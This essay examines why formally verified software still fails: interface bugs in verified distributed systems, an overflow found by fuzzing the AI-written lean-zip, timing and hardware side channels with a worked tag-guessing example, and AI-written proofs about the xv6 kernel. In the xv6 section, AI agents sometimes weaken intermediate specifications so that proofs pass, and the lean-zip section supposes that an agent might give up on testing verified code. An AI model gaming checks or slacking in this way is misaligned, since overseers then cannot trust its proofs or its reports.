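Most of the libcrux bugs were in unverified code around a verified core. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in three verified systems that each run on several machines. That search took more than eight months. In April 2026, an AI agent spent about 19 hours on a narrower search of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified.

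### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

The three systems are IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Such protocols are known to be hard to implement correctly.

Verified code relies on a layer of unverified code to send packets and write to disk, and the proof assumes that this layer behaves in certain ways. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, looking for assumptions that might fail. They also built a tool that makes the network and the file system misbehave as real ones may, for example by delivering a packet twice. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

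| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Interface code: communication | 5 |
| Interface code: disk operations | 3 |
| Interface code: resource limits | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

(The paper mentions four tool bugs at one point, but it describes three, and three is the number that brings the total to 16.)

Eight of the 11 interface bugs were in Verdi and three in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. The components with bugs, including specifications and auxiliary tools, typically had a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on.

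### A packet that arrived twice

Chapar stores values under names, and promises *causal consistency*: anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. One bug broke this promise as follows:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The servers send each other these updates, and client C's server applies them.
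4. The network delivers A's first update to C's server again. The server checks whether it already has everything that this update depends on. It does, so it applies the update a second time, and `key` goes back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA", so it sees an answer to a request that does not seem to exist.

The algorithm behind Chapar assumes a reliable network, but the servers sent their updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their model. They are right, so the mismatch is a model gap. The same assumption caused another bug, in which one lost packet could permanently hide an update and later ones from a server's clients.

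One of the 11 bugs is harder to classify. When a Verdi server falls behind, the leader lists the entries that server has missed, using an OCaml function generated from verified Rocq code. The function calls itself once for each entry, and each call waits for the next to finish, so it uses more stack memory as the list grows. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The lagging server could then have crashed each new leader in turn, until the whole system was down. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug because the OCaml runtime supplies the stack and the proof doesn't cover its size, but a user would have seen verified code crash.

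### A request that could run twice

Suppose a client asks IronFleet to add 1 to a counter and gets no reply. The network may have lost either the request or the reply, so the client sends the request again. If the servers had already carried out the first request, the counter goes up by 2. Servers usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring repeats, so that each request runs exactly once.

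IronFleet's code checked for repeated requests so that it would execute each one only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example counter and proved that together they allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

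The developers answered that they already knew this. IronFleet guarantees *linearizability*, which means roughly that the servers behave like a single machine handling one request at a time. As the developers understand it, linearizability does not require running each request only once, and an application could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to run each request once, though they admit that the omission was not obvious to them at first. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, suggests verifying an application on top of such a library, since the proof would be difficult without the missing property.

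The team also wrote a tool to find such omissions automatically. It disables random pieces of the code and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. In tests on three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the problem in the first, 377 in the second and 8,015 in the third. A developer has to tell it which functions to try.

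The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's example clients. In a branch that runs only when `post` equals "Uploaded", the client asserted that `post` was not empty, when it should have checked `photo`.

### A verifier that accepted every program

IronFleet's build tool ran the Dafny verifier on each file and read its output. If Z3, the solver that Dafny relies on, crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary with no errors, followed by a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted any program, even one that asserted `false`, and produced a binary. The team noticed this because the copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries and could not start.

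The third tool bug made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. Both false reports of success came from code around the verifier's core. But bugs can also occur in the core, as with the Lean kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, which Brossard (2026) describes in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

### No bugs in the protocols

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Each had at least one protocol bug, and together they had 12.

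They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. It is a little safer to compare proportions. The unverified systems had 58 bugs in the parts that most resemble the prototypes (communication, recovery, logging and the protocol), and 12 of these, about a fifth, were in the protocol. If the 11 bugs in Verdi and Chapar had followed the same pattern, about two of them would have been protocol bugs. The chance of seeing none would have been

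$$\left(\tfrac{46}{58}\right)^{11} \approx 0.08.$$

So the absence of protocol bugs is unlikely to be luck, but this is a rough calculation on small numbers, and the two sets of bugs were found in different ways. The eight months of deliberate searching are better evidence.

### A compression library written by AI

Lean's creator describes the origin of lean-zip in an essay, de Moura (2026), *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The result passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that for every compression level $\ell$ and every sequence of bytes $x$ shorter than $2^{30}$ bytes (a gigabyte),

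$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x, \ell)) = x.$$

According to de Moura, the size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) include a version in which the caller chooses the limit.

This theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious files. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip clearly does more than that, since it has other theorems, for example about the compression format and checksums, and it passes zlib's tests.

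The blogger kirancodes describes the April test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The test used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent doing the testing, Claude, might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel, with tools that report memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib.

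In 105,823,818 executions, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $24 + n$ bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round at $2^{64}$. For the largest possible $n$, which is $2^{64} - 1$, the sum is

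$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime therefore set aside 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then read up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes from a file into that space. Anything that did not fit overwrote other memory. The binary search bug was the same kind of error. Only the 24 largest values of $n$ trigger this error, so a test with random sizes would almost never find it, but the largest possible value is an obvious one to try.

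A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the fault. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and its creator can enter any number. lean-zip's archive reader passed that number to the runtime without comparing it with the file's actual length. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first. If the number was very large but not large enough to make the sum wrap, such as several exabytes, the program using lean-zip ran out of memory and crashed.

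One missing check, in a module without any theorems, exposed both faults. Although kirancodes explains this clearly, the same post earlier describes the code under test as "purely the verified code".

According to the post, the runtime fault also affects every Lean 4 program that allocates a byte array. All of these programs contained the faulty code, but an attacker could exploit it only where a program let outsiders choose a size close to $2^{64}$. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in version 4.29.1, on 14 April, and added overflow checks wherever the runtime allocates memory in this way. A request for such a size now produces an out-of-memory error.

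It is less clear how much the proofs contributed to the clean result in the verified code. The unverified archive reader didn't corrupt memory through any fault in its own code either. Lean is designed to prevent such errors in ordinary programs, so an unverified compressor written in Lean might have done just as well. The theorem is about whether decompression returns the original bytes, and kirancodes reports no test of that.

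### Bugs that a test can notice

In both searches, nearly every bug in the running software was outside the verified code. This is partly true by definition, as it was for CompCert. Testing can add evidence about whether the specification and the model are good enough in practice. The strength of that evidence depends on what the testers could notice.

Testers can easily notice a crash, but to recognise a wrong answer they need some independent idea of the right one. This is called the *oracle problem*. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives an example from testing the compilers that graphics drivers use. The rules for rounding are so loose that a program has no single correct image, so his team made altered versions of each program that ought to draw the same picture and looked for large differences between the results.

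Tests of this kind can also miss bugs. For example, one could test a sorting function by running it on a list and its reverse and checking that the outputs match, but a function that drops duplicates would pass.

Fuzzing could not have revealed that IronFleet's specification did not require repeated requests to be ignored, because the running code ignored them anyway. The testers found the omission only because they had their own view of what the specification should contain. The record therefore probably under-represents such gaps compared with crashes.

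Where testers find bugs also depends on where they look. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the verifier's core from their study, and acknowledge that they may have undercounted bugs outside the source code and specifications. The testing toolkit they built from their experience detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but by design it doesn't test verified components, so the bugs it finds will be at the interface, whether or not there are others elsewhere.

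Donaldson points out that whether a tester finds any bugs depends as much on how reliable the system already is, and how much it has been fuzzed, as on the quality of the test. Each of the three prototypes had specially written interface code that few people had used, so a high bug count there is not surprising.

Researchers have also done few searches of this kind. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of bugs in verified software, the Csmith work on compilers. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 systems in use, but for the non-public ones it had to rely on interviews and documents, often from the developers.

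A fairer test runs verified and unverified programs that do the same job on the same inputs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) does this for two proof checkers designed to run inside the Linux kernel. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel if it can establish that they are safe. Under a recent proposal, when the kernel's own analysis can't establish this, the user can supply a proof, which a checker in the kernel accepts or rejects. The Keel checker is a verified replacement for the original one.

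Cai and colleagues gave both checkers about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed, hung, leaked memory or caused a memory-error report. The original checker tried to read from invalid addresses at seven places in its code, and a 180-byte proof was enough to cause this. It also accepted some invalid steps, which the team found by examining cases where the two checkers gave different results.

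The comparison still favours Keel somewhat. Keel's developers ran the test, and they had the fuzzer look for new paths through the original checker's code, so it may have explored Keel's code less thoroughly. Both checkers also rely on the kernel to produce the correct statement for the user to prove. If that statement were wrong, both could accept a valid proof of it, and comparing them would show no difference.

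## Why do timing and other physical leaks escape the proof?

A program can give only correct outputs and still reveal a secret through the time it takes or the power it draws. Most proofs can't exclude these *side channels* because their models don't represent time or power use. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that works on seL4, describes timing channels as "invisible to traditional specification methods, as time is not modelled".

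### What the observer sees

Let $O(p, k)$ be everything an observer can see in the model when a program runs on public input $p$ and secret $k$. Noninterference then requires that changing the secret never changes $O$:

$$\forall p, k, k':\ O(p, k) = O(p, k').$$

Whoever writes the model chooses $O$, and the theorem does not cover anything $O$ leaves out. In the 2013 seL4 proof, a partition can observe the memory, registers and kernel objects that the policy permits. Time appears only as a count of timer interrupts, which every partition is allowed to observe.

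Even this coarse clock could have revealed something about a system call's data. During a long call, the kernel pauses at certain points to check for interrupts. Each check moved the model's clock forward, and the number of checks depends on the data. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by merging everything a partition does between two timer ticks into one step, since no other partition can look at the clock before the second tick.

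The real kernel keeps interrupts off while it handles a system call, so a partition that makes a call just before its time runs out can overrun and delay the next one. Murray and colleagues knew about this channel and others through shared caches, but left them all outside the proof.

### Guessing a tag one byte at a time

Suppose a server obeys a command only if it comes with the right 16-byte *tag*, which the server computes from the command and a secret key. A forger without the key has to guess among $2^{128}$ tags, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The server compares the forger's tag with the right one like this:

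```c
int equal(const uint8_t a[16], const uint8_t b[16]) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

The specification is that the function returns 1 exactly when all 16 bytes match, and it does. But the loop stops at the first mismatch. If the forger's first byte is wrong, the loop runs once. If it is right, the loop runs at least twice and takes slightly longer. So the forger sends the same command up to 256 times, changing only the first byte of the tag, and keeps the value that took longest. The second byte needs at most another 256 attempts, and so on, for a total of at most

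$$16 \times 256 = 4{,}096.$$

One round of the loop takes around a nanosecond, so over a network the forger would have to repeat each measurement many times and average the results. Even with a thousand repetitions per measurement, the attack would take only about four million attempts.

Noninterference needs a small adjustment for this example, because the server has to reveal whether the tag was right. Let $g$ be the guess, $t$ the right tag and $r(g, t)$ the answer. The requirement becomes

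$$r(g, t) = r(g, t') \ \Rightarrow\ O(g, t) = O(g, t').$$

If $O$ contains only the answer, every comparison function satisfies this property, so it is vacuous. If $O$ also contains the number of rounds, the function above violates it. For example, if a guess starts with the bytes 7, 7, the loop stops after one round when the correct tag starts with 8 and after two when it starts with 7, 8, although the answer is 0 both times.

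### Constant-time programming

The usual repair is to look at all 16 bytes every time:

```c
uint8_t d = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    d |= a[i] ^ b[i];
return d == 0;
```

Here `a[i] ^ b[i]` is zero only if the two bytes are equal, and `d` records any difference. The loop always runs 16 times.

*Constant-time* programming applies the same idea to whole libraries. Secrets must not affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Many versions also ban instructions such as division, which take longer for some numbers than for others on certain processors. The running time can still depend on public facts such as the length of a message.

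The rule about addresses exists because of caches. An attacker can fill a cache with data, let the victim run, and then time reading the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used, and so roughly which addresses. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) reproduced such an attack on an old version of GnuPG, an encryption program. A process on another processor core could detect each time the decryption code called its squaring function. The gaps between calls revealed the secret key, because a long gap meant a 1 bit and a short gap meant a 0 bit.

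To state the constant-time property formally, let $\ell(p, k)$ be the list of all branches taken and all addresses used during a run, called its *leakage trace*, and use $\ell$ as $O$. This model still has no clock. It assumes that the duration $T$ of a run depends only on its trace:

$$T = f(\ell).$$

If that is true, runs with equal traces take equal time whatever $f$ is, so nobody needs to know the processor's internals. Bhargavan meant roughly this property when he described libcrux's ML-KEM code as verified for "secret independence". Proving it is much better than ignoring time, but real machines violate the assumption.

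### Compilers that put the branch back

To avoid branching on a secret bit $b$, programmers often use arithmetic. They choose between $x$ and 0 by computing `x & -b`, where `-b` is either all ones or all zeros. An optimizing compiler may recognise this pattern and replace it with a branch to make the code faster. The C standard permits this change because it has no rules about running time, and CompCert's correctness theorem would allow it too.

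In 2024 Antoon Purnal, of the cryptography company PQShield, found that some versions of the Clang compiler added a branch on a secret when compiling the reference code for Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. He recovered a secret key within minutes. The source code had no such branch, so a proof about its leakage trace would have been valid.

Compiler developers can rule this out with a further proof. One way is to show that, for each compiler pass, the trace after the pass is a function of the trace before it. Two runs with equal traces in the source then have equal traces in the machine code. In 2020 Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved that a slightly modified CompCert preserves the constant-time property, reusing much of the existing correctness proof. A similar proof for Jasmin, a language and compiler for fast cryptographic code, followed in 2021. GCC and Clang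 have no such proof, and they compile far more of the cryptographic code in use. Careful developers therefore inspect the machine code or write the sensitive parts in assembly.

### Instructions that run and then don't count

A processor that reaches a branch often predicts which way it will go and runs ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the caches keep whatever the extra instructions loaded. The *Spectre* attacks, disclosed in January 2018, exploit this. Suppose a program checks that an index is within an array before reading from it. In any ordinary model, the program never reads past the end. On the real machine, the processor can wrongly predict that the check will succeed, read a secret from beyond the array, and use it to choose an address for another read. An attacker can then infer the secret from the state of the cache, although neither read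 appears in the leakage trace.

Researchers responded by adding the processor's wrong guesses to the model. A program is *speculatively constant-time* if its trace stays independent of secrets even when an attacker chooses how the processor guesses. Compilers are further behind on this stronger property. In 2025 Santiago Arranz Olmos and colleagues showed that both GCC and Jasmin can compile a program that has it into one that doesn't. They proved that the property is preserved only for a small proof-of-concept compiler based on some of Jasmin's passes.

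### A clock that depends on the data

Modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. Power use depends partly on the data, because changing more bits takes more energy. In 2022 Yingchen Wang and colleagues published *Hertzbleed*, an attack that uses this connection. They recovered secret keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a proposed encryption method. (Mathematicians broke SIKE itself a few weeks later, for unrelated reasons.)

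In such an attack, two runs with different secrets can have identical leakage traces and take the same number of clock cycles, but the cycles differ in length. Removing secret-dependent branches and addresses therefore doesn't help. Fixing the clock speed helps, but it can make the processor much slower.

### RowHammer changes the data itself

In all these cases the program computes what the proof says it computes, and the model is wrong only about what an observer can learn. RowHammer is the opposite case. Any ordinary model of memory includes the rule that writing to one address leaves the others alone, and that reading changes nothing:

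$$\mathrm{write}(m, a, v)(a') = m(a') \quad \text{for } a' \ne a.$$

Real memory chips store bits as electric charge that slowly drains away, so the chips refresh every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly between refreshes can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

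Bit flips are worse for a proof than timing leaks. The seL4 project notes that its assumption about side channels matters for confidentiality but not for functional correctness or integrity. A flipped bit can undermine all three. In a page table, for example, it could give a program access to memory for which it has no capability. Adding arbitrary bit flips to the model would be of little use, because almost no program would be correct in it. The proof has to assume that the hardware prevents them, for example through error correction and extra refreshes.

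### Two thousand hours of measurements on seL4

In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured how much information programs on seL4 could leak to each other through timing. They ran two programs that shared a processor core and had no permitted way to communicate. The sender overwrote a chosen number of cache lines, the small blocks a cache holds. The receiver then counted how many lines of its own data it could access in a millisecond. The more lines the sender had displaced, the lower the count. On the Exynos4412, a 2012 Samsung chip, the receiver made 333 observations a second, each revealing about 7 bits.

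The team tried two defences. *Instruction-based scheduling* switches programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the receiver can't use the switches as a clock. It works only if the receiver has no other clock. *Cache colouring* gives each program its own part of the cache. The results are in bits per second:

| Processor | Released | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
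|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (Intel) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | not measured | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

The Sabre Lite board, which has the longest list of seL4 proofs, uses an iMX.6. These leaks are worst cases because the sender was trying to communicate. An ordinary program would leak less by accident.

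Both defences worked better on simple processors than on complex ones. The receiver's loop had exactly 10 instructions per cache line, so under instruction-based scheduling it should always have counted 10,000 lines in 100,000 instructions. It did so on the simpler chips, but on the Exynos4412 the interrupt that ended each turn arrived slightly late, by an amount that depended on the cache misses the sender had caused.

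Some of the leaks surprised the team. On the AM3358, the processor's cycle counter seemed to miss one cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch. Other programs could read the counter, which created a new channel of 1,100 bits per second. On the Exynos4412, part of the leak that remained after colouring came from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which colouring doesn't divide. Clearing the TLB at every switch reduced the leak from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team couldn't find the source of the rest.

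Cock and colleagues also tested OpenSSL's repair for Lucky 13, an attack that uses the server's response time to distinguish two kinds of network packet. The repaired code still leaked considerably on Arm, although it was supposed to be constant-time. Having the operating system hold each reply until a set time worked better and added 10 microseconds of delay, compared with 60 for OpenSSL's repair.

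### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems provide *time protection* just as they provide memory protection. Their version of seL4 divides programs into *domains* and is designed to prevent hardware state from carrying information between them.

The large caches can be divided by colouring. A cache uses some bits of an address to decide where to keep the data, so two pages of memory that differ in those bits never compete for space. A cache of size $S$ in which each set holds $w$ lines, with pages of size $P$, has

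$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

colours. For the Exynos4412 this is $1{,}048{,}576 / (16 \times 4{,}096) = 16$. The operating system gives each domain pages of different colours.

This doesn't work for the small caches inside each core, the TLB or the branch predictor, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the last domain changed a lot of data, which is itself a leak. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed, about 60 microseconds in the tests.

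The kernel's code is another shared resource. With all user memory coloured, a sender could still transmit 395 bits per second by choosing which system calls to make, because each call left a different pattern in the cache. Ge and colleagues nearly eliminated this channel by giving every domain its own copy of the kernel, in its own colours. They also ensured that a domain's devices could interrupt only that domain.

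Most benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on Intel and less than 1% slower on Arm with half the cache, and the waiting added less than 1%. A few ran faster because an attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Messages between programs became 13–15% slower on Arm, but their speed hardly changed on Intel.

On Arm, the measurements showed no remaining leaks. On Intel, one of the coloured caches still leaked about 0.05 bits per observation. Turning off the *prefetcher*, which loads data a program is predicted to need, removed most of this leak, but the processor had no instruction to reset the prefetcher. Intel also had no usable way to clear only the smallest caches, so the kernel had to fill them with other data and rely on guesses about the undocumented rule for replacing cached data.

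A new instruction for an open-source RISC-V processor, `fence.t`, clears all such state in the core and then waits for a set time. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), it closes every known channel of this kind on that processor, adds 0.4% to the chip's area, and takes no longer than clearing the main data cache.

### How far the proof has come

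A proof of time protection doesn't need to predict how long anything takes. If two domains share no hardware state and each switch between them ends at a fixed time, nothing one domain does can affect the other's timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) claimed on this basis that a proof was possible for hardware that satisfies a suitable contract.

The proof must account for which addresses the kernel uses. The exact order in which the kernel uses them can't be known, because processors reorder instructions in ways their makers don't publish. So the seL4 team couldn't reuse its 2013 solution, which was to add detail to the specification until it left no visible choice open. Buckley and colleagues instead used the set of all addresses the kernel might touch, and considered every possible sequence within that set. They proved that the system has time protection if the set always stays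 inside the running domain's share of memory and the hardware meets the contract.

Nobody has yet proved that the seL4 kernel meets the first condition. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (November 2025), Liang wrote that the effort depends on an open question: "Does the kernel itself obey the security policy?" Colouring the memory of user programs doesn't answer the question, because the kernel can reach any physical address.

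The first attempt recorded each address in the model's state as the kernel used it. As a result, many functions that had left the state unchanged now modified it, which broke older proofs that relied on the state staying the same. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 places where proofs broke, not including those the team had already fixed. The team has since switched to fixing each domain's share in advance and checking every access against it, which doesn't require recording anything in the model's state.

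Liang tried part of this method on a few simple functions. Repairing the first function's proof took about five weeks and the second's about one, though much of the difference came from learning the tools. Liang also assumed an unproved result about a harder function, which searches the tree of capabilities. In June 2026, Sison reported that the proof for the abstract specification was in progress and that the refinement to C was still to come. The abstract of a September talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) still described the work as ongoing.

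The planned theorem covers one processor core and domains that are forbidden to communicate. Allowing even one-way communication is difficult. Suppose domain S may send data to domain T through a shared page, but T must not send anything back. When T reads the page, it changes which parts of the page are in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own reads. Sison's group is now testing hardware that can clear just one part of a large cache.

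### Can a leakage model be complete?

Processor makers leave these details unspecified so that old programs run on new chips and designers stay free to improve the hardware. A modeller can respond by assuming the worst, as constant-time programming does when it treats every address as visible to an attacker. This assumption covers any rule a cache might use to replace its contents, but not a kind of leak that nobody has thought of. In 2024 researchers showed with an attack called GoFetch that the prefetcher in some Apple chips examines data in memory and, if a value looks like an address, loads whatever is there. Constant-time code never uses a secret to choose an address, but its data can still contain secrets, which the prefetcher could leak by treating that data as addresses.

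Measurement can't rule out these leaks either. Cock and colleagues estimated that detecting a leak of 10 bits per second would take about 32,000 samples for every possible input. They also point out that when their test finds nothing, "that is not evidence of no channel".

The remaining option is to rely on a promise from the manufacturer. Arm and Intel publish lists of instructions whose timing, in a special mode, doesn't depend on the data. These lists are useful, but a promise about clock cycles doesn't prevent Hertzbleed, and users can't check the promise if the chip's design is secret. With an open design, researchers could try to prove that the circuit description has the promised timing. They would still have to trust that the physical chip matches the description, and the proof wouldn't cover power use or RowHammer, which arise in the physical chip.

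Sison (2026) writes that the time protection proof will "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract". That contract also has limits. Buckley and colleagues exclude power and temperature because, they argue, using them generally requires physical access or proximity, but Hertzbleed had shown a year earlier that differences in power use can be detected through timing over a network.

So a leakage model can cover every leak that a contract describes, but not every leak in the machine. The seL4 project accepts this and writes that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". In 2013 Murray and colleagues argued that the best anyone could expect on ordinary hardware was to reduce leaks to a rate that suits the system's risks. The acceptable rate depends on what the system protects. At 25 bits per second, a one-gigabyte video would take ten years to leak, but a 1,024-bit key would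 take 41 seconds.

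## Can the gap be closed by proving more?

Many of the faults described so far were just outside a proof, in a runtime, a boot sequence or a few hundred lines of assembly. An obvious response is to extend the proofs to cover those parts. For decades few teams could afford to do this, but in December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification cheap enough for much more software. In the autumn of 2026, three projects used AI agents to prove theorems about compiled programs: a teaching kernel, 123 open-source libraries, and a test program built on Signal's code.

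These theorems have the same form as the earlier ones, but $P$ is now the string of bytes that the processor runs, and $M$ describes a processor instead of a programming language.

### A kernel from its first instruction

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system from MIT, used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), two MIT researchers present a proof about the binary file that a compiler produces from xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for the 2009 proof of seL4.

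The theorem is about an eight-core machine that has exactly these bytes in memory whenever it starts. In every execution of the model, the kernel maintains its invariants, regardless of the order in which cores and devices act and interrupts and power failures occur. User programs therefore cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent if the power fails halfway through a write.

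A second theorem covers what a person at the console sees. Let $h$ be the history of everything typed and printed. Then

$$\mathrm{disc}(h) \Rightarrow \mathrm{legal}(h),$$

where $\mathrm{disc}(h)$ means that the user typed only commands the theorem covers, and $\mathrm{legal}(h)$ means that the output is one of those allowed. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, and nothing else. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell, any output is allowed from then on, even after a restart. The kernel's own invariants still hold.

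The table compares this proof with the one for seL4.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Compiler | Checked by a separate tool on some processors | Not trusted |
| Devices that write to memory directly (DMA) | Assumed absent or well behaved | Disk controller included |
| Address translation and its cache | Managed correctly, by assumption | Included |
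| Several cores | Not covered | Eight |
| Leaks between programs | Excluded on some processors, apart from timing | Not covered |

The xv6 theorem also doesn't guarantee progress. A kernel that printed nothing or never let a certain process run would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system in an emulator and saw the expected output, so the theorem at least applies to a system that works.

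### How the proof fits together

A kernel like this is hard to verify because events can happen in so many orders. Suppose two cores each run `count++`, which can compile to a load, an addition and a store. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. The proof handles this through *ownership*. Code may use a piece of memory only if its proof owns that piece, and two proofs can't own the same piece at once. While the lock protecting `count` is free, the lock owns `count`. A core that acquires the lock receives ownership and must return it when releasing the lock. The proof of the code in between can therefore ignore the other cores.

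Each function has a conditional specification: the machine can safely run forever from the function's first instruction if the caller proves the same for the point where the function returns. An ordinary postcondition doesn't suit this level because a processor never finishes and an interrupt can arrive at any instruction.

Claude agents wrote the proofs and most of the intermediate specifications. The two researchers designed the framework and the main layers, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They didn't need to read the proofs, since Rocq checks them. They reviewed the intermediate specifications less strictly than the final theorem, although agents sometimes weakened these specifications to make a proof easier. If the specification of `read` guarantees too little, the proof about `cat`, which prints files, fails, and if it guarantees too much, the proof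 of `read` itself fails.

This protection covers only what the final theorem depends on. The console theorem covers `echo`, `cat`, `grep`, `sync` and a sandbox command called `seccomp`. It would still hold if `mkdir` gave new directories the wrong names, as long as the file system remained consistent. People therefore still have to read the final theorem to find what it leaves out.

The sandbox lets a user run an unverified program, and the theorem guarantees that the program won't change any files except those it already has open. But the program can still write to the console, so it could print a fake shell prompt and wait for the user to type something. The theorem therefore allows any output from that point until the machine restarts.

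When proofs are about machine code, any change to the C source can break many of them by moving instructions and addresses throughout the binary. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent repaired the proofs within several hours each time, a job they think human proof engineers would have been unlikely to take on.

### Testing the model

The xv6 theorem depends on the proof checker, the processor model, and the researchers' own model of memory, the interrupt controller and the devices. The researchers have since ported the whole development to Lean, which makes the theorem less dependent on any one checker, but the models require a different kind of evidence.

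To get it, they wrote short assembly programs that each leave their results in a 4-kilobyte page of memory. They ran these tests on an emulator, a commercial RISC-V board, and a simulation of an open-source processor, then proved that the model could produce every page they observed. If a test had several possible results because two cores raced to use the same memory, they had to find an order of events in the model that led to each result they saw.

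The tests check that the model allows what real machines do. If the model also allows behavior that no real machine shows, the theorem is harder to prove but still applies to the real machine. A test also passes if it reaches an operation the model leaves undefined, because a separate part of the proof shows that xv6 never performs such operations.

The disk and console tests ran only on the emulator, because the other two systems have different devices. So the disk model has matched another piece of software, but nobody has compared it with a physical disk controller.

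One known limit of the memory model is that it assumes other cores see a core's writes in the order it made them, whereas the RISC-V standard lets processors reorder writes. When xv6 starts, the first core prepares the kernel's data and then sets the variable `started` to 1, which the other cores are waiting for. On a processor that reorders writes, another core could see the 1 before the data unless the code contains an instruction that forces the order. The proof ensures that xv6 has every such instruction the model requires, but a processor that allows more reordering than the model might need more. The model also assumes that reads return only values that were written, so it excludes bit flips caused by RowHammer.

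### Bugs in the kernel and in the processor's description

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the processor model that the researchers had not introduced themselves. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has adopted a formal description of the processor written in a language called Sail. Tools translate this description into Rocq, Lean and other languages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed an error in the description before relying on it, and found another in the translation to Lean.

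Errors in a processor model are most dangerous when the model rules out behavior that real processors exhibit, because a kernel can then be proved correct and still fail on those processors.

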